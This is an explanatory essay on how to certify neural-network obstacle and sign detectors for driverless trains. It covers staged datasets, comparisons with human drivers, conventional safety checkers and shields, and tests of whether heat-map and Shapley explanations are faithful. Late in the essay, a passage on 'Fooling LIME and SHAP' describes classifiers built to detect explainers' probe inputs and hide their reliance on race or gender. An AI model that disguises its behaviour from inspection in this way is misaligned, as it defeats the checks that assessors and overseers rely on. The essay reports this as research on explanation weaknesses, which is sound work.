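More recordings alone would not solve the problem. Recordings of ordinary journeys show the railway as it is, but hardly ever contain a dangerous encounter. Staged recordings contain many, but in proportions that the organisers chose. For *RailGoerl24*, the organisers filmed volunteers at a test centre near Görlitz on a single day in April 2024, including children, elderly people, a person lying on the track and someone in a kangaroo costume. The train always moved away from the volunteers for safety, and there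 are no night scenes. Engineers could measure the miss rate for each kind of person and weight it by how often such people get onto real tracks, but they would need reliable figures for that. DB InfraGO's recordings from Hamburg and Berlin have 225 labels for wheelchairs, all from one of the two vehicles.

The organisers at Görlitz also left the volunteers' faces unblurred, because a network could otherwise learn to detect the blur instead of the person, just as it might rely on platform edges. A measured error rate holds in service only if the features the network relies on are still present. This is presumably why Peleska and colleagues, although they rely on statistics, also want evidence that the network reaches correct results "for the correct reasons".

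A simulator could produce 300,000 encounters quickly, in any weather. But if one real encounter in 1,000 differs from its simulated version in a way that makes the detector fail, the real miss rate is at least about one in 1,000, however many simulated encounters the detector passes. This mismatch is one of the concerns safe.trAIn left open. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that good tools are lacking even for deciding what data to collect.

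### Comparison with a human driver

All these figures start from a numerical target. A railway could instead compare the detector with the driver it replaces. Under the non-regression principle, a change must leave the railway at least as safe as before. Rosic, Stamenkovic and colleagues describe a German study, launched at the end of 2020, to define what automated trains need to be as safe as manually driven ones.

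The legal route would be to treat the driver as a reference system. EPSF thought this a poor fit because the interfaces differ, but *RailGoerl24* reads the same rules more favourably. The paper argues that an ordinary colour camera resembles the human eye more than a laser scanner does, which is partly why the researchers used a single camera on the train. On that reading, a laser scanner would weaken the legal comparison even if it made the train safer.

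Comparing a detector with human drivers could greatly shorten testing. If drivers missed 1% of obstacles, a detector would need about 300 encounters without a miss to show that it was no worse. But researchers must first measure how often drivers miss obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, use simulator measurements and describe each test by the obstacle's apparent size, the train's speed, the train protection system and the contrast. Suppose drivers in such a study missed 10 of 1,000 obstacles. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, so a cautious assessor would use 0.5% and require 600 encounters without a miss. Drivers who know they are in an experiment may also be more alert than drivers late in a night shift, which would make the standard stricter than one based on real service.

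A fair comparison has to include the response to a detection. Drivers can sound the horn as well as brake, and a warning may save someone when the train cannot stop in time. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) covers both responses.

Delseny and colleagues point out that people are not perfectly consistent either, so machine learning might make a railway safer overall. That is a good reason not to demand perfection of a detector. However, human drivers and a detector can have the same average failure rate and still pose different risks. A driver who looks away at the wrong moment endangers one train, and the next driver will probably see the same obstacle. If a whole fleet uses one network that has not learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair, every train in the fleet will miss that person.

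## The case for an independent checker

Engineers can design a train to stay safe even when the network is wrong. The network outputs an answer, such as "the next 300 metres of track are free", and a small conventional program, the checker, decides whether the train may act on it. If no unsafe answer can get past the checker, the network's mistakes can delay passengers but not endanger them. Engineers then have to verify only the checker, even if they can't explain how the network reaches its answers.

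The idea of an independent checker depends on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, like a sudoku. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for self-driving cars. The main controller, which may contain neural networks, submits every action it proposes with a certificate containing sensor readings that should show the action is safe. A separate monitor tests these readings against fixed rules and blocks the action if they fail.

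The main example is a car with a laser scanner in falling snow, where some beams bounce off snowflakes. A simple monitor checking every reading would either brake for the snow or, with a looser threshold, ignore a motorcycle. Under certified control, the controller removes the snowflake readings and submits the remaining points to the monitor. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them stay below a set limit. A beam that returns from beyond the stopping distance must have had a clear path, so any closer obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one beam. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and removes its points, the resulting gap fails the check.

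Jackson and colleagues tested an independent checker, which they called a monitor, on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code, and they proved it correct by hand. The controller had 2,162 lines, although 2,064 belonged to two general-purpose libraries.

### CLEARSY's track checker

The safety software company CLEARSY applied the idea to trains in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) puts the position plainly: safety "relies solely on the controller", so nobody has to justify how the network works inside. The technical details come from a conference presentation by the UIC's Frédéric Henon. As Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes it, the system works as follows:

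1. Two cameras at the front of the train film the track. The network receives images from the first camera only.
2. The network, a U-Net, which assigns a label to each part of an image, marks the path of the free track.
3. The checker takes the second camera's image and looks for a rail on each side of this path. It uses edge detection, which finds abrupt changes in brightness, and it searches only along the lines that the network proposed.
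4. The checker tests whether the lines could be real rails. They must be parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and they must not curve or climb more sharply than a railway can.
5. The checker calculates the distance to the end of the path and sends it to the train. If it cannot confirm a free track, it sends 0.

The two images match only if both cameras work and point the right way, so the comparison also reveals a broken or displaced camera.

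The geometry comes from the standard model of a pinhole camera. On straight, level track, two rails at a distance of Z metres appear

w = f × 1.435 / Z

pixels apart, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,500, the rails are 43 pixels apart at 50 metres but only 7 at 300 metres. A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about a metre in the first case and by 40 or 50 metres in the second. Henon acknowledges that the distances were inaccurate because the cameras had no zoom.

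The safety argument starts from the requirement that the distance sent to the train must always be shorter than the free track. This holds if every accepted path is free track, the formulas are right, the code implements them correctly, and the hardware is reliable. None of these conditions concerns the network, so a developer could try to classify it as software without a safety role, for which EN 50716 does not recommend against machine learning.

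The published results give little evidence of how well the checker works. CLEARSY trained the network on 650 images from a train-driving game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. Henon calls the training set a bit small and unbalanced, and describes the system as a proof of concept, not a product. The presentation does not report how often the checker accepted a blocked track or rejected a free one, so this evidence is not enough to support CLEARSY's claim that the study demonstrates the approach's "reliability". CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) announced that the UIC would soon publish a methodology and a recommendation.

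The weakest step is the assumption that an accepted path is free. Henon argues that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train. A car or a fallen tree would interrupt the lines, but a person might not. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the middle of a straight, level track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands between the rails. The person hides a strip of track that widens with distance but never exceeds about 1.15 metres, so both rails remain visible. Every check that Henon lists concerns the rails, not the space between them. The network might not mark such a path, but the safety argument is supposed to hold whatever the network does.

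### KI-LOK's sign checker

The German project KI-LOK tested a similar checker much more thoroughly. It ran from April 2021 to September 2024, and its partners were Hitachi Rail, Fraunhofer FOKUS, Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and two smaller companies. Its main case study was a driverless locomotive in a shunting yard, where railways sort wagons. In the Düsseldorf group's final report (*Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, 2024), Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach conclude that nobody can describe correct obstacle detection mathematically. The group therefore did not prove the obstacle-detection network correct and built conventional safeguards around it.

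One safeguard checks shunting signs. The stop sign Sh0 and the permission signs Sh1 and Wn7 each contain two half-circles, and only the angle of these differs: 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. A YOLOv8 network finds a sign in the camera image, names it and draws a box around it. The checker cuts out the box, converts it to grey, traces the outlines in it, and looks for a pair that satisfies these rules:

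- Their areas differ by at most 20%.
- Their angles differ by at most 20%.
- Their sizes lie within set limits.
- They do not overlap.
- Both are within 18 degrees of the expected angle.

The last rule accepts angles up to 18 degrees for a stop sign and from 27 to 63 degrees for Sh1. The ranges do not overlap, so the same pair of half-circles cannot pass as both "stop" and "go".

Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, tested the checker on 45,472 generated images containing 74,935 signs. They made the images by distorting a few pictures of signs with noise, blur, scaling and brightness changes, then pasting one to four into each view from a train cab. A false detection means that the network either reported a sign that was not there or gave a sign the wrong name.

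| Network | False detections before the check | After | Correct detections before the check | After | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3.2 million parameters) | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 | 19% |
| Medium (11.2 million) | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 | 19% |
| Large (25.9 million) | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 | 9% |

The checker removed almost every false detection, and each check took only about 0.7 milliseconds. But it also made the system miss more signs. With the checker, the share of all signs that the small network correctly recognised fell from 54% to 44%. The published recall, the share of real signs the system finds, fell only from 71% to 66% because the calculation does not count rejected detections as misses.

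Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) report a similar outcome from an earlier round on 28,283 images in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*. The checker cut the small network's false detections from 4,597 to 2, but it also cut the correct ones from 25,514 to 21,714. All these images contain distorted copies of a few pictures, so they test the checker on much less variety than a real yard would. In *A Formal Model of Train Control with AI-Based Obstacle Detection*, Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues (2023) report that, on a small set of other sign images, the checker removed all the false detections but rejected 17% of the correctly recognised stop signs and 39% of the Sh1 signs. They attribute these rejections to signs that were too small even for a person to recognise.

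### The formal model and the simulated yard

The second safeguard limits what the train may do with the network's results. The Düsseldorf group modelled the yard in B, a formal language based on logic and set theory that railways already use for train control software. The model covers the signals, switches, obstacles, train movements and the rules of the steering system. In it, the network's reports may be correct, wrong or missing.

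The group wanted to prove that the train never gets into a dangerous situation if the network recognises everything correctly. They confirmed this with a model checker for reduced versions of the model, but the full version had too many states to check. Such a proof also does not show what happens when the network makes mistakes, so the group turned to simulation.

The B model also served as a "safety shield", a set of rules that blocks unsafe movements while the train runs. The shield contains a map of the signals. It ignores any signal that the neural network detects in the wrong place, and it stops the train if the network detects nothing where the map shows a signal.

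In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) connected the model to the real network and the real checker. At each step, the simulation picked a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals, and ran the network on it. It then had a 75% chance of moving the train; otherwise, it changed something in the yard, such as a signal. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further. The researchers ran each combination of safeguards 500 times.

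| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled, in model units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker, but not for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 |
| Checker for all signals | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield, and checker except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Shield, and checker for all signals | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect scores in the first two rows are worthless because the network reported so many nonexistent stop signals that the train halted almost immediately.

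Adding the full checker to the shield raised the number of dangerous runs from 86 to 185. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to permission signals that switched back to "stop" after the network had correctly recognised them. The network recognised the stop signal too, but the checker rejected that detection. The shield no longer intervened, presumably because the train had already recognised a signal at that position, and the train ran past the stop signal.

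The checker was wrong to demand proof for stop signals. A train needs good evidence before it moves, but it should be able to stop on suspicion alone. Jackson and colleagues avoid this mistake because their certificates support a proposed action, such as driving on, rather than everything the network recognises. In the simulation, exempting stop signals from the check removed almost all the harm, and the remaining difference, 80.4% against 82.8%, could easily be chance. With this exemption, however, the checker added no measurable safety to the shield.

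These percentages don't estimate the risk in a real yard, because the group did not try to train an especially good network (it needed mistakes to test the safeguards on) and the simulation strung together separate video images instead of following a real journey. Even so, dangerous situations occurred in 17% of runs under the best combination that let the train move. That is far too many, and Gruteser and colleagues conclude that the shield needs to protect better against missed signals.

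### Reasons that engineers can read

A checker restores some of what engineers lose with an opaque network. When it rejects an answer, it can report which rule the answer broke, for example "half-circles at 31 degrees, but a stop sign allows at most 18" or "no right-hand rail beyond 120 metres". The broken rule caused the rejection, so no separate method has to reconstruct the reason. Engineers can also trace each rule to a hazard and test it on its own, as they would in an interlocking.

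Reading the rules can also reveal mistakes. In the sign checker, the angles of the two half-circles may differ by at most 20%. For an Sh1 sign at 45 degrees, this allows a difference of 9 degrees. But the half-circles of a stop sign are nearly horizontal, and if the checker measures them at 2 and 3 degrees, they differ by more than 20%. Under the published rule, the checker would reject a correct stop sign. Gruteser and colleagues found unexpectedly many rejections of correct stop signals in some scenes, and this rule may be one cause. An engineer could replace the percentage with a fixed number of degrees without changing anything else.

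The reasons explain why the train stopped or kept going, but not why the network proposed what it did. "No half-circles found" could also mean that the sign was dirty or too far away, or that there was no sign at all.

A checker that works on images also needs image processing. KI-LOK's checker finds outlines with OpenCV, a widely used library that nobody has formally verified, and Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified their own code. Even verified code could apply rules that describe the world incorrectly. One of the false detections that the checker accepted met every rule for a stop sign. Roßbach and Leuschel note that an angle limit below 8 degrees would have excluded it, but a stricter limit would also reject more real signs.

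Few objects have features as simple as two half-circles. Leuschel and colleagues had some success checking the network's marking of the rails by calculating the curve of the train's own track to catch errors in direction. But they see little promise in extending the approach to other kinds of signs and objects.

### Checking that nothing is there

A checker can only test what the network reports. If the network misses a stop signal, it outputs no bounding box or label for the checker to reject. Roßbach and Leuschel acknowledge this and leave missed signs to other safeguards. A map helps with missed signals because it shows where to expect them, but it can't help with missed people because it doesn't show where they are.

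The solution is to make the network prove that the track is free, instead of reporting what is on it, and to stop the train if it cannot. Both CLEARSY's path and the laser certificate work this way. This matters when sensors fail together, as when dense fog blinds two cameras at once. Such a failure is dangerous if the train drives on unless a camera reports an obstacle, but a train that drives on only while the checker can detect the rails will brake when fog hides them.

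The strength of the proof depends on the evidence the checker requires. Visible rails, for example, do not rule out a person between them. The laser certificate covers the space itself, but it rules out only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the gaps between the beams. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, the gaps are about 1 metre at 600 metres, the detection range that safe.trAIn required, so a person could stand in one. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it may stop the train unnecessarily.

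A railway could combine the two designs. The checked path would show where the track runs, and the laser points would show that the space above it is empty. Henon expects a real system to combine several sensors. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a monitor could have its own sensor, with the main controller supplying only the location to check. CLEARSY's checker uses its second camera in essentially this way. However, each new sensor adds rules and code, and the checker would have to remain small enough to verify.

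### False alarms and stopped trains

A checker that requires proof will often fail to get it, for example when snow covers the rails or a hillside hides them on a curve. If CLEARSY's 90% accuracy meant that the network failed on one image in ten, a camera taking 25 images a second would produce two or three failures every second. The train would not have to brake for each one. If the checker has just confirmed 500 metres of free track, a train at 160 km/h uses up 44 metres of it each second and can continue while the remainder exceeds its braking distance. But somebody could step onto the track in the meantime, so the time allowed between confirmations has to be short.

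Curves are harder because the track stays out of sight for longer. Drivers often travel too fast to stop within the distance they can see, and rely on signals to keep other trains out of the way. A driverless train that needed proof that the track was clear over its whole braking distance would have to slow down for many bends where a driver would not.

A train can stop when in doubt because the signalling system protects it from the trains behind. Sudden braking on a motorway can itself cause a crash, and Jackson and colleagues concede that their approach becomes more problematic where the intervention is risky. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so rejecting an unsafe action is not enough. Jackson and colleagues describe how the Boeing 777 runs a second, simpler controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, alongside its main one. A checker for an aircraft would need a similar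 fallback, and engineers would have to verify both that the checker works and that the fallback can fly the aircraft.

Stopping is not always safe for a train. Emergency braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and people stuck in a train for hours may climb out onto the track. In EPSF's example of a fire beside the line, the train has to accelerate away from the smoke. A checker that responded to any uncertainty by braking could leave the train standing next to the fire.

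## Whether explanations describe what the model computes

When a checker rejects an answer, the rule it reports is the real reason. A heat map may not show what the network actually used, because a separate method produces it after the network has finished. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues call such explanations "a representation of the model's reasoning, not the reality". If a map highlighted the person when the network had used the platform edge, the assessor would be worse off than with no map.

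An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Nobody can check this directly for a large network, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Looking at a saliency map is also a poor test, since a map that highlights a person in the image looks right even if the network relied on something else. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly by randomizing the network's weights, deleting the inputs that the explanation marks as important, comparing explanation methods with one another, or planting a fault to see whether the explanation reveals it.

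### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they redrew the heat map and compared it with the original. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning.

One of their measures of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the n parts of an image by importance in both maps and calculates

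r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of part i. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

In another test, the labels of the training images were shuffled and a new network was trained until it matched more than 95% of them. It could only do this by memorising, so its maps should also differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

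Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird in the test image was still visible much later, so someone judging by eye could have accepted a map of a network that had learned nothing.

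The verdict on Guided Backpropagation was probably too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and passed. When an image contains a single object, there may be little else to highlight, so even a scrambled network can produce a plausible map.

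The outcome also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scrambled the weights of three detectors, judged the resulting maps by eye on 15 images, and scored each method out of 7. All four explanation methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On the older Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. The sample is small, but a rail developer who switches to a different detector should repeat the test. Even a map that passes can highlight the wrong thing, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights.

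### Deleting what the explanation marks

If the parts that a map highlights really matter, hiding them should lower the score quickly. *Soft-CAM* describes a typical procedure for medical images. *Soft-CAM* (2025) divides each image into patches of 33 by 33 pixels, ranks them by importance, and hides them one after another. With s₀ as the original score and sₖ as the score after hiding the top k patches, the result is roughly

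deletion score = (1/K) × (s₁/s₀ + s₂/s₀ + … + s_K/s₀)

and a lower value indicates a more faithful map. The insertion test works the other way round. It starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important parts first, so a higher value is better.

The detector in the Shapley example scored 0.9 with both the person and the platform edge visible, 0.5 with only the person, 0.3 with only the edge and 0.1 with neither. A map that ranks the person first gets a deletion score of (0.3 + 0.1)/(2 × 0.9), or 0.22. One that ranks the platform edge first gets 0.33. Lower is better, so the test correctly ranks the first map above the second.

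For object detectors, *EIVE* (2026) applies both tests twice, once to the confidence in the object's class and once to the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, lists insertion and deletion among the three most common measures. The third is a version of the pointing game, which checks whether the area highlighted by the heatmap falls on the object.

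These measures often give conflicting results. *PIEDet* (2026) compares several methods on ExDark, a set of images taken in poor light, a condition that matters for trains.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Hottest point lies on the object | Share of heat on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.08 | 0.58 | 27% | 15% |
| Score-CAM | 0.11 | 0.47 | 40% | 40% |
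| D-RISE | 0.07 | 0.39 | 46% | 13% |
| ODAM | 0.19 | 0.36 | 41% | 36% |

D-RISE hides random parts of the image and measures how the detection changes. Its maps are the most likely to have their hottest point on the object, but they have the worst insertion score and the smallest share of heat on the object. ODAM, a gradient method designed for detectors, looks best overall. However, *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that ODAM's maps for another detector, DETR, actually explain the difference from a hidden baseline, and judges them inferior to a rival method's.

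The last two columns report the pointing game, which tests plausibility (agreement with human labels) rather than faithfulness, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out. If a detector relies on platform edges, a faithful explanation should highlight those edges and miss the labelled object. The scoring rule also affects the ranking. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so hundreds of pixels can tie for the highest value, and the usual rule counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random removes most of the advantage of LIME and Kernel SHAP.

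A more basic weakness of deletion, which LIME shares, is that it produces unrealistic images. If a detector has learned to respond to long straight lines, the border of a grey square placed over a person could raise the "human" score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one. In rail, the choice of score matters most when the detector misses someone, because tracking "no obstacle" tests the explanation of the mistake, while tracking "human" tests what little response the detector had to the person.

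Researchers can avoid the grey squares by deleting the supposedly important pixels from all the training images, retraining the network and measuring how far its accuracy falls. Several well-known methods did little better in this test than a random ranking of pixels. But the retrained network is a different network, and may have learned to use whatever information was left. A later test called ROAD fills the gaps with plausible values and needs no retraining. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, these tests usually rank methods differently, and a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM has beaten leading methods on existing measures. A good deletion score therefore gives an assessor only weak evidence that an explanation describes what the model computes.

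Explanations may also be least faithful where the model performs badly, which is where engineers most need them. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports a test of Grad-CAM on detectors of faked images and video from 20 different generators. The researchers removed regions and compared the drop in the detector's score with the importance that Grad-CAM had assigned to them. The two matched where the detector was good at spotting fakes and were unrelated where it was bad. The correlation between competence and faithfulness was 0.94. If rail detectors behave similarly, heat maps would be least reliable in the scenes where the detector fails, such as those with people in dark clothing at dusk.

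### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations for the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. To see how large a disagreement that is, suppose one method ranks five parts of an image in the order person, platform edge, mast, track, sky. Another ranks them mast, platform edge, person, sky, track. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so

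r = 1 − 6 × 10 / (5 × 24) = 0.5

An engineer would conclude from one explanation that the detector relies on people and from the other that it relies on masts.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a Shih Tzu?", and finds that existing measures mostly test the first. EPSF's camera needs the second kind of explanation, because confusing a rock with a tree is harmless but confusing it with smoke is not. Sarpong and Commey trace other disagreements to assumptions about what an absent input means or what to compare the image with. They conclude that no method avoids such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

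If several methods agree on an explanation, an assessor has some evidence for it, but *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) points out that all the methods may give the same wrong explanation. For example, methods that grey out patches of an image all test the model on unrealistic images.

### Two sensors on the same axle

The assumption about missing inputs can completely change an explanation when the inputs are correlated. Suppose two sensors, A and B, measure the temperature of the same axle bearing. Their readings are in standard deviations above average, and their correlation ρ is 0.98. A fault model ignores B and outputs A's reading. Both sensors read 1, so the model outputs 1.

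To calculate Shapley values, an engineer needs the model's output when one or both readings are missing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to replace a missing reading. The engineer can ignore the other sensor and use typical values of the missing one, which for this model amounts to using the average, 0. Or the engineer can estimate the missing reading from the other sensor. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a reading of 1 on B implies an expected reading of 0.98 on A.

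| | Ignoring the other sensor | Estimating from the other sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither reading | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A only | 1 | 1 |
| Output with B only | 0 | 0.98 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to A | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | (1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.51 |
| Credit to B | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 | (0.98 + 0)/2 = 0.49 |

In general, the estimating method credits A with 1 − ρ/2 and B with ρ/2. Both columns are correct calculations for the same model.

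If A stuck at a normal reading, the model would never raise an alarm. The right-hand column is dangerous in a safety case because an assessor could take the nearly equal credits to mean that the train would still detect a hot bearing through B if A failed. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a model without body mass index, and the estimating method still gave body mass index some of the credit.

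Ignoring the other sensor creates unrealistic combinations, such as a hot A with an average B. Suppose the model also adds 5 × (A − B) whenever A is higher. With both sensors at 1, the term is 0 and the output is still 1. But with A at 1 and B at its average of 0, the output is 6. Using averages therefore gives A a credit of 3.5 and B a credit of −2.5. These credits mostly describe how the model behaves when the sensors disagree, which doesn't affect today's output.

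*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both approaches are seriously flawed. Chen and colleagues think ignoring the correlation suits explaining a particular model, while estimating is right for learning about the world. A safety case concerns a particular model, so the engineer should ignore the correlation. The odd combinations this creates are even useful, because a failed sensor produces the same kind. The engineer should still show the assessor the outputs along with the credits.

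Retraining adds another problem. If A and B carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on A, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on B. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use this to prove that no ranking of such inputs can have all of the following properties:

- It is faithful, so it puts A first for one model and B first for the other.
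- It is stable, so it gives the same order for both models.
- It is complete, so it always puts one input ahead of the other.

The researchers checked their four-line proof with the proof program Lean. When two inputs are interchangeable, retraining can reverse their order in the explanation half the time. In the researchers' survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging the explanations of at least 25 retrained models cuts the reversals to under 1%, but the interchangeable inputs then tie. A tie is reasonable for someone studying bearings, but a train carries only one of those models, and the average hides which sensor that model depends on. Rail engineers should instead accept that rankings may change between retrainings, and repeat the explanation after each one.

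### Identical explanations for different behaviour

Even without correlated inputs, an explanation can leave out what an assessor most wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, among them SHAP and integrated gradients. They use "complete" to mean that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. In such a model the contribution of input j must therefore be

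fⱼ(xⱼ) − (average of fⱼ over the baseline)

Suppose a bearing's temperature adds 0.2 to the fault score at the baseline of 40 °C and 0.5 at the current 70 °C. Temperature's contribution is the difference, 0.3. Two models that match at these temperatures would get the same explanation even if, above 70 °C, one model's score kept rising and the other's fell so sharply that a burning bearing looked healthy.

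Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any moderately rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only such an explanation cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the model is sensitive to an input it should ignore. These are worst-case results, and many real models do better, but an assessor who has only the explanation cannot tell whether the model being assessed is one of them. The researchers recommend instead changing the input many times and watching the output, which for the bearing means running the model at 71, 75 and 90 °C.

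A manufacturer could also exploit this gap on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) disguised classifiers that used only a person's race or gender. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, which look different from real data. The disguised classifiers detected the altered inputs and based their answers on an innocent feature instead. LIME then ranked an innocent feature first in 100% of cases on two datasets and 91% on the third. For SHAP, the figures were 100%, 85% and 84%, although the classifiers built to fool it gave the same answers as the originals on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

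Researchers have since proposed countermeasures, such as *SHLIME* (2025). A train manufacturer has little reason to cheat like this, but LIME's explanations could still be misleading by accident if the network treats images with grey patches differently from real track.

### Finding faults and showing their absence

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that the tests are improving. *DeepFaith* (2025) brings ten measures of faithfulness into one framework and proves that, under certain conditions, a single explanation can score best on all of them. Developers could then aim for that explanation instead of choosing between conflicting scores. However, all ten measures work by altering the input and watching the output, so they could all fail to detect the same errors.

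Another option would be to work out everything the network does. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has found it difficult to give a complete account of a network's mechanisms. The team's experience is with language models, which are far larger than a camera detector, so it doesn't establish whether a complete account is possible for rail.

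Planted faults provide better evidence than any of the ten measures, because researchers know the right answer. They add a feature to the training images that predicts the label, and train a network on them. They then add and remove the feature in test images to confirm that the network relies on it, and check whether the explanation highlights it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* used this approach with two-object images, and the maps highlighted the object that determined the label. This result supports heat maps, but separate objects are an easier case than an orange jacket on the person.

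Networks with built-in explanations also need such tests. *Interpretable Railway Object Classification using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) applies a prototype network to the *OSDaR23* rail images and reports "visually robust prototypes". The appearance of the prototypes does not show whether the network matches images to them based on the right features.

The best argument for imperfect explanations is still that engineers can test a suspicion without having to trust the heat map that raised it. A calculation shows why explanations are better at finding faults than at showing their absence. Suppose one detector in ten relies on the surroundings instead of the person, and an explanation method raises suspicion about 80% of these faulty detectors but also about 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 detectors:

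| | Faulty | Sound | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious explanation | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Clean explanation | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

Most suspicions are false alarms, but engineers can test each one directly and would find 80 of the 100 faulty detectors. A clean explanation lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.7%. That helps, but nobody would let a detector control the brakes on that basis, and a clean explanation gives engineers no suspicion to test directly. The 80% figure is also invented, and certifiers can't determine how much weight to give a clean explanation until someone measures it for rail detectors.

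### An experiment on a rail detector

TU Dresden's *New project* (2023) announced XRAISE, a project funded by Germany's Federal Railway Authority to study from 2024 to 2026 how explanations can improve the safety evaluation of AI in trains. An experiment with planted faults in a person detector could settle most of the dispute.

The images could come from *RailGoerl24*, whose organisers left faces unblurred so that a network would not learn to detect the blur. The researchers would put that fault back deliberately, along with others in different places:

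- Blurred faces, so that the false clue lies on the person.
- A small marker board beside each person, so that it lies outside.
- Slightly brighter images whenever a person is present, so that it has no location at all.

The researchers would train at least 59 networks with each fault and as many without any. They would then remove the planted feature from test images and count a network as faulty only if it missed many more people. The minimum of 59 comes from the same arithmetic as the test drives. If the explanations exposed the fault in all 59 networks, the researchers could be 95% confident that the explanations expose more than 95% of such faults, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

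Separate groups of engineers would examine the networks without knowing which were faulty or what the faults might be. One group would receive heat maps and Shapley values. Another would receive no explanations, but could spend the same number of hours running the networks on altered images, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A third would receive edge-detector maps that looked like real explanations. Each group would name what it thought each network relied on. Müller and Klausing (2026) have already used images of railway trespassers to study whether people notice when an AI relies on irrelevant background, although their AI was simulated.

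The researchers should test every suspicion before counting it as a false alarm. All the recordings come from one site on one day, so even the networks without a planted fault may have learned a quirk of that site, and a group that suspected this would be right.

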